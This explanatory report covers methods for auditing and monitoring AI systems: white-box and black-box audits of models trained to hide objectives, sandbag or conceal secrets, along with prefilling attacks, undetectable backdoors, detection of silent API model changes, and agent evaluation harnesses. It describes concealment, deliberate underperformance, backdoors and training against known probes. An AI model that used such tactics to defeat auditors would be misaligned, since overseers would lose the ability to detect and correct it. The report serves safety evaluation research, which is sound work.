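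One of Casper and colleagues' best arguments concerns systems with several parts. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request for help with a cyberattack. The model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the requests before they reached it. An evaluator with only black-box access cannot tell which happened. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about the chatbot as sold, but it matters a great deal if the developer plans to offer the same model to businesses without the filter.

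They also point out that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor could write new tests, but would have to keep them secret. Access to internals gives the auditor another way to look for the flaw, although a developer who knows which probes the auditor uses might be able to train against those too.

A model's weights are the same in every context, but its activations depend on the inputs an evaluator runs. An evaluator who never mentions chemistry may find no trace of dangerous chemical knowledge in the activations. This weakens the argument for deeper access when it relies on Tlaie and Farrell's claim that inspecting a model's inner workings can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of the context in which the model is used.

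Casper and colleagues review existing work, and many of their examples of powerful white-box attacks come from image recognition. They acknowledge that such attacks are harder to design for text, because text can only be changed in whole words or symbols, and that some of the most effective attacks on language models rely on people. They also say that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much these methods help an auditor today.

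### What happens when auditors get different access?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared audits with different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

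This is weaker evidence for deeper access than it appears, because only one team had less access. The other three could search the training data as well as see inside the model, so the result does not show how much seeing inside the model helped them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, led by the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that deliberately underperform. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. Probes of the models' internals were more promising but also unreliable. Training on a correct demonstration of the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

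Cywiński and colleagues found that black-box methods could do better. They trained three types of model to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One knew the user's gender, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using different tools.

The most effective tools forced the model to continue text it had not written. In prefilling, for example, the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Such methods uncovered the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the model's internals also helped with these two secrets, but less. Almost no tool worked when the evaluator asked directly for the secret word.

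Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of it. In an earlier draft, the white-box tools seemed much better at finding the secret word, but the researchers had trained the model on little besides the secret, which left unusually clear traces in its activations. When they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, most of the advantage disappeared. Results from models with planted secrets may therefore overstate how well white-box tools would work on a secret that arose during ordinary training.

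The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It used an AI agent as the auditor because a person who has played such a game once already knows the answer. The agent audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

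The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, or nearly 12,000 times in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
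| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a second model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a second model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the internals, but they needed a larger interface than a chat window. A service that accepts only user messages would not let an evaluator write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. Without the second model's prompts, the same three tools achieved between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. The agent often ignored these tools or used them badly.

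White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference when the model had learned from sample conversations. They lowered the success rate on models given the stronger training by 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools distracted the agent. For instance, models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

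The pattern varied by behaviour. One of the document-trained models with weaker concealment was sceptical of laws that regulate AI. The agent discovered this by chatting with the model in only one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, raised the count to eight. A tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the best black-box tools reached 15.

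None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found this behaviour after it had the model write users' messages and the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Several of the tools examined activations from 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered such a specific behaviour.

These results are good evidence that an evaluator should try richer prompting before seeking access to internals, but they do not show that internals are less informative. The limit on the agent's writing did not cover the output of its tools, so some tools may have used many more queries than others. A more capable agent might also make better use of white-box data. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

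### Can internals reveal outputs too rare to sample?

The advantage of deeper access is clearer when the evaluator wants to know how likely an output is. An evaluator who samples at random needs about 3 billion runs without the output to show that it occurs less than once in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether an evaluator could use gradients and activations to estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs.

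The experiments used language models with one, two or four layers and eight types of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model giving a chosen token the highest score of any possible next token, which happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The true rates were measured from about 4.3 billion runs, while each estimation method could use only 65,536.

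Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that an output occurs once in 10 million inputs. Gradients show which input tokens make it more likely, and the evaluator draws inputs containing more of them, so that the output now occurs once in 100. If the inputs that cause it are 100,000 times as common as before, each occurrence counts as only 1/100,000, which gives the right answer of one in 10 million. In general, if *p*(*x*) is the original probability of an input and *q*(*x*) the new one, the estimate is the average, over inputs drawn from *q*, of

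*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) if the output occurs, and 0 if it does not.

This only works if the search finds inputs that cause the output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, just as with random sampling.

Wu and Hilton's other approach works without finding such an input. In its main version, the evaluator records the activations just before the model chooses its output and splits each recording into two parts: the part along a direction that favours the rare output, and the rest. The evaluator then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the output. From 65,536 recordings, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial examples. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, because otherwise many of the combinations could never occur in the real model.

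Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates from each method using the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have these rates, since they are what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare event in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. At each stage, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the output, copies them and varies the copies slightly. It then multiplies the stages' probabilities to estimate the probability of the event. The estimate's accuracy depends on a statistical model of which activations are realistic.

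Which method was better depended on how underestimates and overestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the staged method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on the other model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might prefer the method that errs on the high side. An evaluator who wants to avoid false alarms might choose the staged method instead.

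The choice of internal signal can also matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses internal representations to guide a similar search. Its average estimates for one rare event ranged from about 5 to 13 in 100,000, depending on the layer and settings.

Such methods will be hard to check on a large model. Wu and Hilton could measure the true rates only because their models were small enough to run billions of times. The event they measured was also a single token, whereas harmful advice can take many forms, and an evaluator would need precise definitions of both the harmful advice and the inputs users send.

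### Why can a fully visible system still be hard to verify?

A neural network's weights are instructions for calculating the output for any given input. They do not list what happens in every case, the way a combination lock's transition table does, and there may be far too many inputs to try.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows how serious this problem is for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose an evaluator wants to prove that no input within a certain range produces an output above a certain limit. If the evaluator knows which units pass on their numbers and which produce zero, the network reduces to linear equations and the question is easy. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, a number with 91 digits.

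The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. The running time of every known general method grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Some networks can still be checked. Katz and colleagues' program skips many patterns that cannot affect the answer, and it proved several properties of 300-unit networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions. But large language models have billions of weights, and "never gives dangerous advice" is much harder to express as a limit on a number.

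A dishonest developer can make verification harder still. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who trains a model for a client and secretly plants a backdoor. With the right key, the developer can slightly change any input to get the output they want. The paper proves that, for certain simple kinds of network, the client cannot feasibly distinguish the model from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography.

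The developer hides this backdoor in the random numbers used in training, which look exactly like honestly chosen ones, so evidence about where those numbers came from could be more useful than any inspection of the finished model. The paper's other main construction applies to any kind of model, but it guarantees only that someone with black-box access can't detect the backdoor. Neither result shows that an evaluator would miss an accidental fault or the less sophisticated backdoors that researchers have planted in language models.

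### Can one set of white-box tools work on every design?

Tools that read internals usually have to be fitted to a particular model. Researchers must train a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations, so Cywiński and colleagues chose models that already had a published one. The tools in *AuditBench* read or alter activations at layers 40 and 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, layers that do not exist in a smaller network. Even within one model family, the best layer to read can change with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that signs that the model recognised a test were clearest in the later layers of Gemma 2-2B but in earlier layers of the family's 27B model.

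Different kinds of systems may have no internal signal in common. A planning program has no activations, and a neural network usually has no list of preconditions, so an interface that required either would exclude some robots. If each developer instead exposed whatever internals its system had, the results would be hard to compare. Unlike a black-box audit, an audit based on activations may also need new tools after the developer changes the architecture.

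Fine-tuning is easier to standardise. A developer could offer a service that accepts example inputs and outputs, trains a copy of the system on them and lets the evaluator query that copy. The evaluator would not need to know the architecture and could use the same examples on different language models. The service would not work for robots that run on planning programs, which do not learn from examples. The developer would also have to pay for the training and prevent anyone from using the service to build a dangerous system.

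## How can an evaluation keep up when the system or its surroundings change?

An evaluator who tests a delivery robot in March learns how its current software performs in its current building, on the jobs people currently give it. By June, all three may be different. An update may have changed the software, or the robot may have learned from its deliveries. The building may have a new floor that gets slippery in the rain. The staff may have started asking the robot to carry hot soup as well as parcels.

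Different changes affect different results. If only the jobs change, a capability model still applies, and the evaluator can search it for a way to do the new job. A success rate may need recalculating, because it depends on the mix of jobs. A new floor may change the effects of a few actions, while a software update could change the effects of any action. Repeating the whole evaluation would cover every case but takes a lot of testing, so researchers have looked for ways to find what changed and test only that.

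### Updating an old capability model

*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents an algorithm called Differential Assessment of AI Systems (DAAISy). The paper gives the example of a rover that could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who still rely on the old model would schedule more samples than the rover can collect.

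DAAISy starts from the old capability model and a trace, which is a short record of what the updated rover did and the states it passed through. It then works as follows:

1. It compares the trace with the old model and marks every slot that may have changed.
2. It erases the marked slots and keeps the rest of the old model.
3. It queries the rover to fill in the erased slots, ruling out wrong values as the original interrogation module does.

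If the trace includes the action, the query is simple. Suppose the rover's battery was full when it collected a rock. DAAISy recreates that state without the full battery and tells the rover to collect the rock again. If this fails, the action needs a full battery. For actions that are not in the trace, DAAISy has to compute its queries with a planning program, as the original module does.

New abilities are fairly easy to spot because using one contradicts the old model. If the rover collects a rock with its battery a quarter full, the old precondition must be wrong. Lost abilities leave no such evidence. If the rover now needs a full battery, it will still collect rocks when the battery is full, which is consistent with the old model, and the trace won't show that it would have failed with half a charge.

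Nayyar and colleagues' method can find losses from a trace only if the rover has an optimal planning mode, in which it always reaches its goal in as few steps as possible. Suppose the rover has a half-full battery and is next to a rock. The old model predicts that it can collect the rock in one step, but the updated rover recharges first and takes two. A rover in optimal planning mode would not take an unnecessary step, so collecting the rock immediately must no longer work or no longer have the same effect. DAAISy therefore marks all the slots for that action. Without this mode, the rover might have recharged as a precaution or because it planned badly.

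DAAISy requires a larger interface than the original module, which only needed a system to carry out instructions. For DAAISy, the system must also accept goals and find the shortest plan for each. Some planning programs can do this, but a neural network trained to act usually cannot guarantee that its plan is the shortest.

An evaluator who controls the starting state can look for some losses without this mode by running each action twice, as in the earlier check of a robot's stated preconditions. This should expose any precondition the update added. The nine actions in the Rovers planning domain would take 18 queries, plus more to identify the new precondition after a failure.

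### What DAAISy saves and what it misses

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning domains. They used each standard domain as the updated system and created "old" models by randomly changing slots in it. DAAISy received a single ten-step trace for each domain. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the slots had changed.

| Domain | Starting from scratch | DAAISy |
|---|---|---|
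| Gripper | 15 | 6.5 |
| Miconic | 32 | 7.7 |
| Satellite | 34 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 11.4 |
| Termes | 115 | 27 |
| Rovers | 316 | 61 |

DAAISy saved 57% to 81% of the queries, and it needed fewer queries when less had changed. The middle column shows how many queries the original module took to match DAAISy's accuracy, which is fewer than it needs for a complete model.

DAAISy's models can contain errors, whereas the original module always produced a correct model in these tests. DAAISy finds the right value for every slot it marks but leaves the others unchanged. If the rover never takes a picture during the ten steps, for example, DAAISy may fail to detect a change to how its camera works. When more than half of the slots had changed, DAAISy's models had at least 70% of their slots right in five of the six domains. For comparison, an old model with half its slots wrong has the other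 50% right before the first query.

Some finite set of observations would reveal every change, but an evaluator cannot tell from a trace whether it contains them all. Nayyar and colleagues also leave open how much a system has to change before it is better to start from scratch. Their random changes may be a poor guide, because a real update probably affects a few related actions, and a short trace could include all of them or none.

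Missed changes matter most for claims that a robot never does something, because one outdated slot in the capability model can hide a route to a harmful state. DAAISy also assumes that the old vocabulary is still adequate. If the updated rover stops working when dust covers its sensors and the vocabulary has no predicate for dust, DAAISy cannot describe the change.

### Hosted models that change without notice

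*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the provider of a hosted language model can change its weights, safety policies or servers while customers keep using the same address, whereas companies normally decide when to adopt a new version of a software library. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that DeepSeek kept the name *deepseek-chat* through ten documented releases in 19 months. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, infrastructure bugs made Claude's responses worse for weeks before Anthropic detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

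Some sellers may also substitute a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them. Eleven of 24 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic responses. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Neither result proves substitution, because the identification test is probabilistic and a badly run service could also lower the score. But papers that relied on these services may have reported results for the wrong model.

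### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An evaluator can compare two endpoints without knowing anything about the models behind them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several responses to each prompt from both endpoints, A and B. They measure the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

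If two responses from the same endpoint match at 12 positions on average and two from different endpoints match at nine, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the evaluator can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate the result each time. If shuffled groups rarely produce a result as large as 6, the endpoints probably behave differently. The evaluator can also use this test to compare an endpoint with their own copy of the published weights, or with responses saved from the same endpoint months earlier.

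Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints with the weights that Meta had published for four Llama models and found that 11 of the endpoints differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a provider had watermarked a model's text or stored its weights at lower precision to save money.

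*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that needs fewer queries to the endpoint but more of the evaluator's own computation. For each prompt, it compares one response from the endpoint with about 100 from a copy of the model that the evaluator runs. The evaluator cannot run that copy if the developer has not published the weights.

A difference between endpoints does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own system prompts and sampling settings, usually without documenting them, so an evaluator who compares an endpoint with a single reference setup may mistake these choices for substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, only 8% of the time. But the test also flagged the same model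 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning changed, so an evaluator would need to know the reasoning setting before treating a flag as evidence of fraud.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could randomly mix responses from the correct model and a substitute. If the substitute answers 5% of requests, an evaluator who sends ten requests has a 60% chance of never reaching it.

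### Is tracking token probabilities really 1,000 times cheaper?

Continuous monitoring needs a cheaper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends an endpoint the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request alongside a different mix of other requests. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several replies, measures how far the averages have moved from those of an earlier set, and shuffles replies between the two sets to check whether chance could explain the difference.

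The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly monitoring with their test at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a test that uses 100 algebra questions.

The token counts and prices in the paper support this ratio, but the yearly figures cover only one reply per prompt each hour. Chauvin and colleagues evaluated a version of the test that compares two sets of ten replies. If the evaluator keeps the earlier set and collects ten new replies per prompt every hour, all three costs are ten times higher, but the ratio stays the same. The ratio arises because, in each round, Gao and colleagues' test uses 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens, whereas log-probability tracking uses one prompt and a one-token reply.

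A text-only test can also use one-token replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny numerical variations can make it return either one. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens disappears from the replies. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes arbitrarily easy to detect if there is a tie and nearly impossible to detect if one token is clearly ahead.

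B3IT sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same one three times in a row. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

The table shows the cost of running a full round of each test every hour at the same prices. AUROC here measures how well a test distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones.

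| Test | Evaluator sees | Requests per round | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | 0.88 | $3,320 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text | 250 | 0.67 | $1,460 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities | 10 | 0.92 | $1.40 |
| B3IT | Text | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Most of the thousandfold saving therefore comes from requesting very short replies. Access to probabilities reduces the cost by only about a third compared with B3IT. B3IT's AUROC comes from more models and a wider range of changes than the other three AUROCs, so its slightly lower value may not be meaningful.

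B3IT also works on more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues got probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. In the later study, they found suitable near ties on 78% of 131 endpoints. Both methods depend on the provider accepting requests for very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the paper's prices, this makes each request about 12 times as expensive.

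### What do the alarms mean?

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly. In the B3IT study, eight of 53 endpoints appeared to change within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these cases Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

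These tests detect that something changed but not what it was or whether it matters. A single step of fine-tuning can set off an alarm even though it may make no practical difference, and so can new server hardware. An alarm is therefore mainly a reason to repeat more expensive tests.

A system can become less safe without setting off an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes affect the first token of a reply. This is reasonable for changes to the weights, but Abraham and Bucknall stress that providers also change other parts of a service, such as system prompts, safety filters and the rules that decide which model answers a request. If a provider weakened a filter that blocks only questions about weapons, the reply to "x" would probably stay the same, so an evaluator who wants to detect the change has to keep sending questions about weapons.

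*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for such tests. The evaluator sends the same requests to the old and new versions, records whether each one answers, declines or passes the request to a person, and calculates the share of requests for which the outcome differs:

D = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)].

Some differences may be improvements, so the evaluator has to read the requests that produced them. D also misses cases in which both versions answer but only one is correct. Differences can also arise by chance. If a model randomly declines a request half of the time, two runs of the same version will differ half of the time, so the evaluator also needs to know how often two runs of the old version differ.

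### Which results carry over to new surroundings?

A system can become less reliable when its surroundings change, even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds on 98% of trips over dry floors and 70% over wet ones. If 5% of trips in the test building involved wet floors, its overall success rate there was 96.6%. In a building where half the trips involve wet floors, it would be 84%. To calculate the new rate without running the robot again, an evaluator needs separate results for each type of floor, not just the overall rate. The calculation also assumes that the robot's success rate on each type of floor is the same in both buildings. The same method works when new users ask for a different mix of familiar jobs, but it cannot predict performance on a job the evaluator never tested.

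New tools require some new queries. If the robot gains an arm that can open doors, the evaluator can add the new action to the capability model, test when it works, and search the model again. The search has to cover the old actions too, because a robot that could never reach the stairs may now be able to open the door to them. Testing only the new action is enough only if the old actions still behave as before. A language model may use its old tools differently once it has a new one, so the evaluator would have to retest those as well.

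Moving from a simulator to the real world changes many conditions at once. The evaluator can measure the difference by choosing real deliveries at random and recreating each one in the simulator. A real delivery can fail only if the simulated one also fails or the two disagree, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement.

If the simulator and the real robot agree on 59 out of 59 deliveries, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 5% of deliveries. If the simulated failure rate is 1%, the real failure rate is then at most about 6%. To lower the 5% limit to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 real deliveries, as many as it would take to establish such a low failure rate without a simulator. Simulators are more useful for finding rare failures, because the evaluator can confirm a simulated failure with a few real trials.

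If the software and the building have both changed, the evaluator may need the old software to find out which change caused a problem. Suppose the success rate falls from 96% to 80% after an update and a move to a new building. If the old software also achieves about 80% in the new building, the move probably caused the drop. If it still achieves 96% there, the cause is the update itself or how the new software handles this building.

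*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that learns a model of its environment while the environment and its tasks keep changing. The agent identifies gaps in its knowledge and explores those first. In tests, it needed far fewer samples than other planning and learning methods. An outside evaluator could choose queries in a similar way, but the paper's theoretical results on convergence apply only when the environment stops changing.

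### What does change add to the minimal interface?

A robot that passes every test in March may receive an update in April that makes it ignore people in its way, so the March results alone cannot establish that it will be safe in May. The evaluator needs a way to learn about later changes, and four additions to the interface can help.

A version identifier shows which system a result describes. To be useful, it has to change whenever anything that affects the system's behaviour changes, including the system prompt and safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model developers and found that all of them offered versioned identifiers, but only Anthropic named a fixed version, available through its API, in its safety evaluations. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was running. One rater scored all the developers, though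 a co-author checked the evidence. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so changing the contents changes the code. An evaluator also needs a reason to trust the identifier it is given.

If developers give notice of changes, the evaluator can retest before people rely on the new version. Eight of the nine developers published changelogs, but only three or four of them (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals, and updated documentation after a smaller measured drift. Developers would also have to disclose any change to components such as filters and tools, even if they noticed no effect on behaviour. The thresholds are still undecided, and a developer could learn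 to keep results on the published tests stable while behaviour drifted elsewhere.

After an update, an evaluator needs a working frozen copy of the old version to run new tests on it, though saved responses are enough for repeating old tests. Another company may still offer a version after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, for example, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. A copy hosted elsewhere may behave differently, because the host can add its own filters or store the weights at lower precision. For a robot that learns from every delivery, the developer would have to save a copy on the day of the test and switch off learning whenever the evaluator used it.

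Repeat access lets the evaluator check whether old results still hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking each part of a system as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, review a model after each major release, and monitor its API continuously. The auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrade or withdraw the conclusion when those conditions no longer apply. Even frequent checks can miss a temporary change. The B3IT study sampled each endpoint once a day and counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would not have reported a model that behaved differently for one weekend.

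These additions can partly replace one another. With a reliable identifier and notice of every change, the evaluator has less need to repeat tests of the system itself, though they still have to watch for changes in its surroundings. With repeat access, the evaluator can detect many changes even without an identifier or notice. An evaluator can monitor an endpoint for a few dollars a year, but a frozen copy puts the cost on the developer, who has to keep running an old model that may have few paying customers.

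## What common interface could test agents built on language models?

A one-token reply can reveal that a language model has changed, but testing an agent built on that model requires a much larger interface. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model in a loop. The model reads the current state, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. The harness is the software that connects the model to its surroundings. It includes the prompts, tools and memory, and in a test it also includes the scoring. Developers usually build one harness for their agent and evaluators build another for their test, so someone has to make the two work together.

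### Why text in and text out is too little

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. The agent looks up her booking, checks the fare rules, charges a card and replies, "You're on the 6 pm flight." An evaluator who sees only this reply cannot tell whether the booking changed or which card the agent charged. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents used the wrong credit card in flight-booking tests.

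The evaluator also can't write all the inputs in advance, because much of what the agent reads comes from its tools. If the agent searches for flights on the wrong date, the test has to return the flights for that date. The evaluator therefore needs an environment that responds to whatever the agent does, much like the simulators used for planning agents. To make results comparable, a test has to fix at least six things:

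- the task statement, including any hints
- the tools the agent may use
- the starting state of the environment and of the agent's memory
- the budget of time, steps, tokens or money
- the stopping rule, which determines when a run ends and what counts as an answer
- the record of actions that the evaluator keeps

Small differences in the task statement can affect an agent's results more than the choice of language model. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and a collection of published specialist models that might help. Some agents received no further information, while others learned which specialist model went with the task, how to run it, or the full recipe. This information affected the results more than the time limit, which ranged from 5 to 20 minutes, or the size of the agent's own language model. Extra time helped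 only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

Tools affect behaviour as well as ability. In the same study, asking agents to verify their answers barely changed how they verified them, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed this substantially. More tools can also make an agent worse. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on seven benchmarks, first with only the tools for each type of task and then with the tools for all of them at once. Average scores fell by 7% to 31%, with GPT-5 dropping from 60.9 to 47.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the least, and it did better on web searches because it found useful tools from other benchmarks.

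An agent can fail a task only because its budget was too small. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the developers of one coding agent limited spending to $4 per task, so a repair that would have cost $5 counted as unsolved. A larger budget does not always improve results, though. When Li and colleagues told agents to keep working instead of finishing, accuracy often levelled off or fell, and agents failed some problems they had solved in shorter runs. The evaluator therefore has to specify whether the agent may stop when it thinks it has finished.

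An evaluator can use the record of actions to find out what a score means. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that test data had leaked into one agent's harness, which invalidated its results. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends publishing enough of the log to replay a run, along with the exact versions of the tasks and the environment.

Even with all six fixed, an agent may act differently from one run to the next. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same configuration, so a leaderboard that ranks agents by a single run may mostly reflect chance. Averaging ten runs of each configuration would reduce that share of the variance to about 11%.

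### Three hundred connectors or 35 adapters

Suppose 20 developers each have an agent and 15 research groups each have a benchmark. If every benchmark has its own interface, testing every agent on every benchmark takes 20 × 15 = 300 custom connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each benchmark needs one adapter, for a total of 20 + 15 = 35. Adding an agent then takes one adapter instead of 15 connectors. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses this argument to justify a common task format, in which each task includes an instruction, an environment, tests that check for success and a solution that shows the task is possible.

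Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. If every connector or adapter took that long, 300 connectors would take one person nearly six years and 35 adapters about eight months. An adapter may be harder to build, because it has to work with agents or benchmarks its author has never seen. But the adapters would still take less work in total unless each one took more than eight times as long as a connector.

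The shared protocol also shifts work from evaluators, who often write the connectors themselves, to developers, who would each supply an adapter. It doesn't reduce the cost of running the tests, since there are still 300 combinations of agent and benchmark. At $1.84 per run, the average in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, running 100 tasks for each combination would cost about $55,000.

### What current designs require of the agent

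Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) requires only that the developer wrap the agent in a Python function that takes an input and returns responses. HAL then runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which reduces evaluation time from weeks to hours, and logs the model calls and their cost. The researchers used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000.

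Getting agents to run through this simple function takes a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues had to modify some agents' harnesses because the harnesses could fail without reporting an error, which made the agents look less capable than they were. Other agents worked with only one company's models. Several stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from its API.

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. Evaluators can build tests from datasets, agents, tools and scorers, or choose from over 200 ready-made evaluations listed in the institute's *Inspect* guide. The institute reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

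The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* documentation describes a way to connect an existing agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to Inspect. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and sends its model requests to a local address. Inspect records these requests and passes them to the model under evaluation. The developer doesn't have to rewrite the agent's loop, but the agent has to use OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's request format. The evaluator must also be able to install the agent and redirect its requests, which is impossible if the agent exists only as a hosted service.

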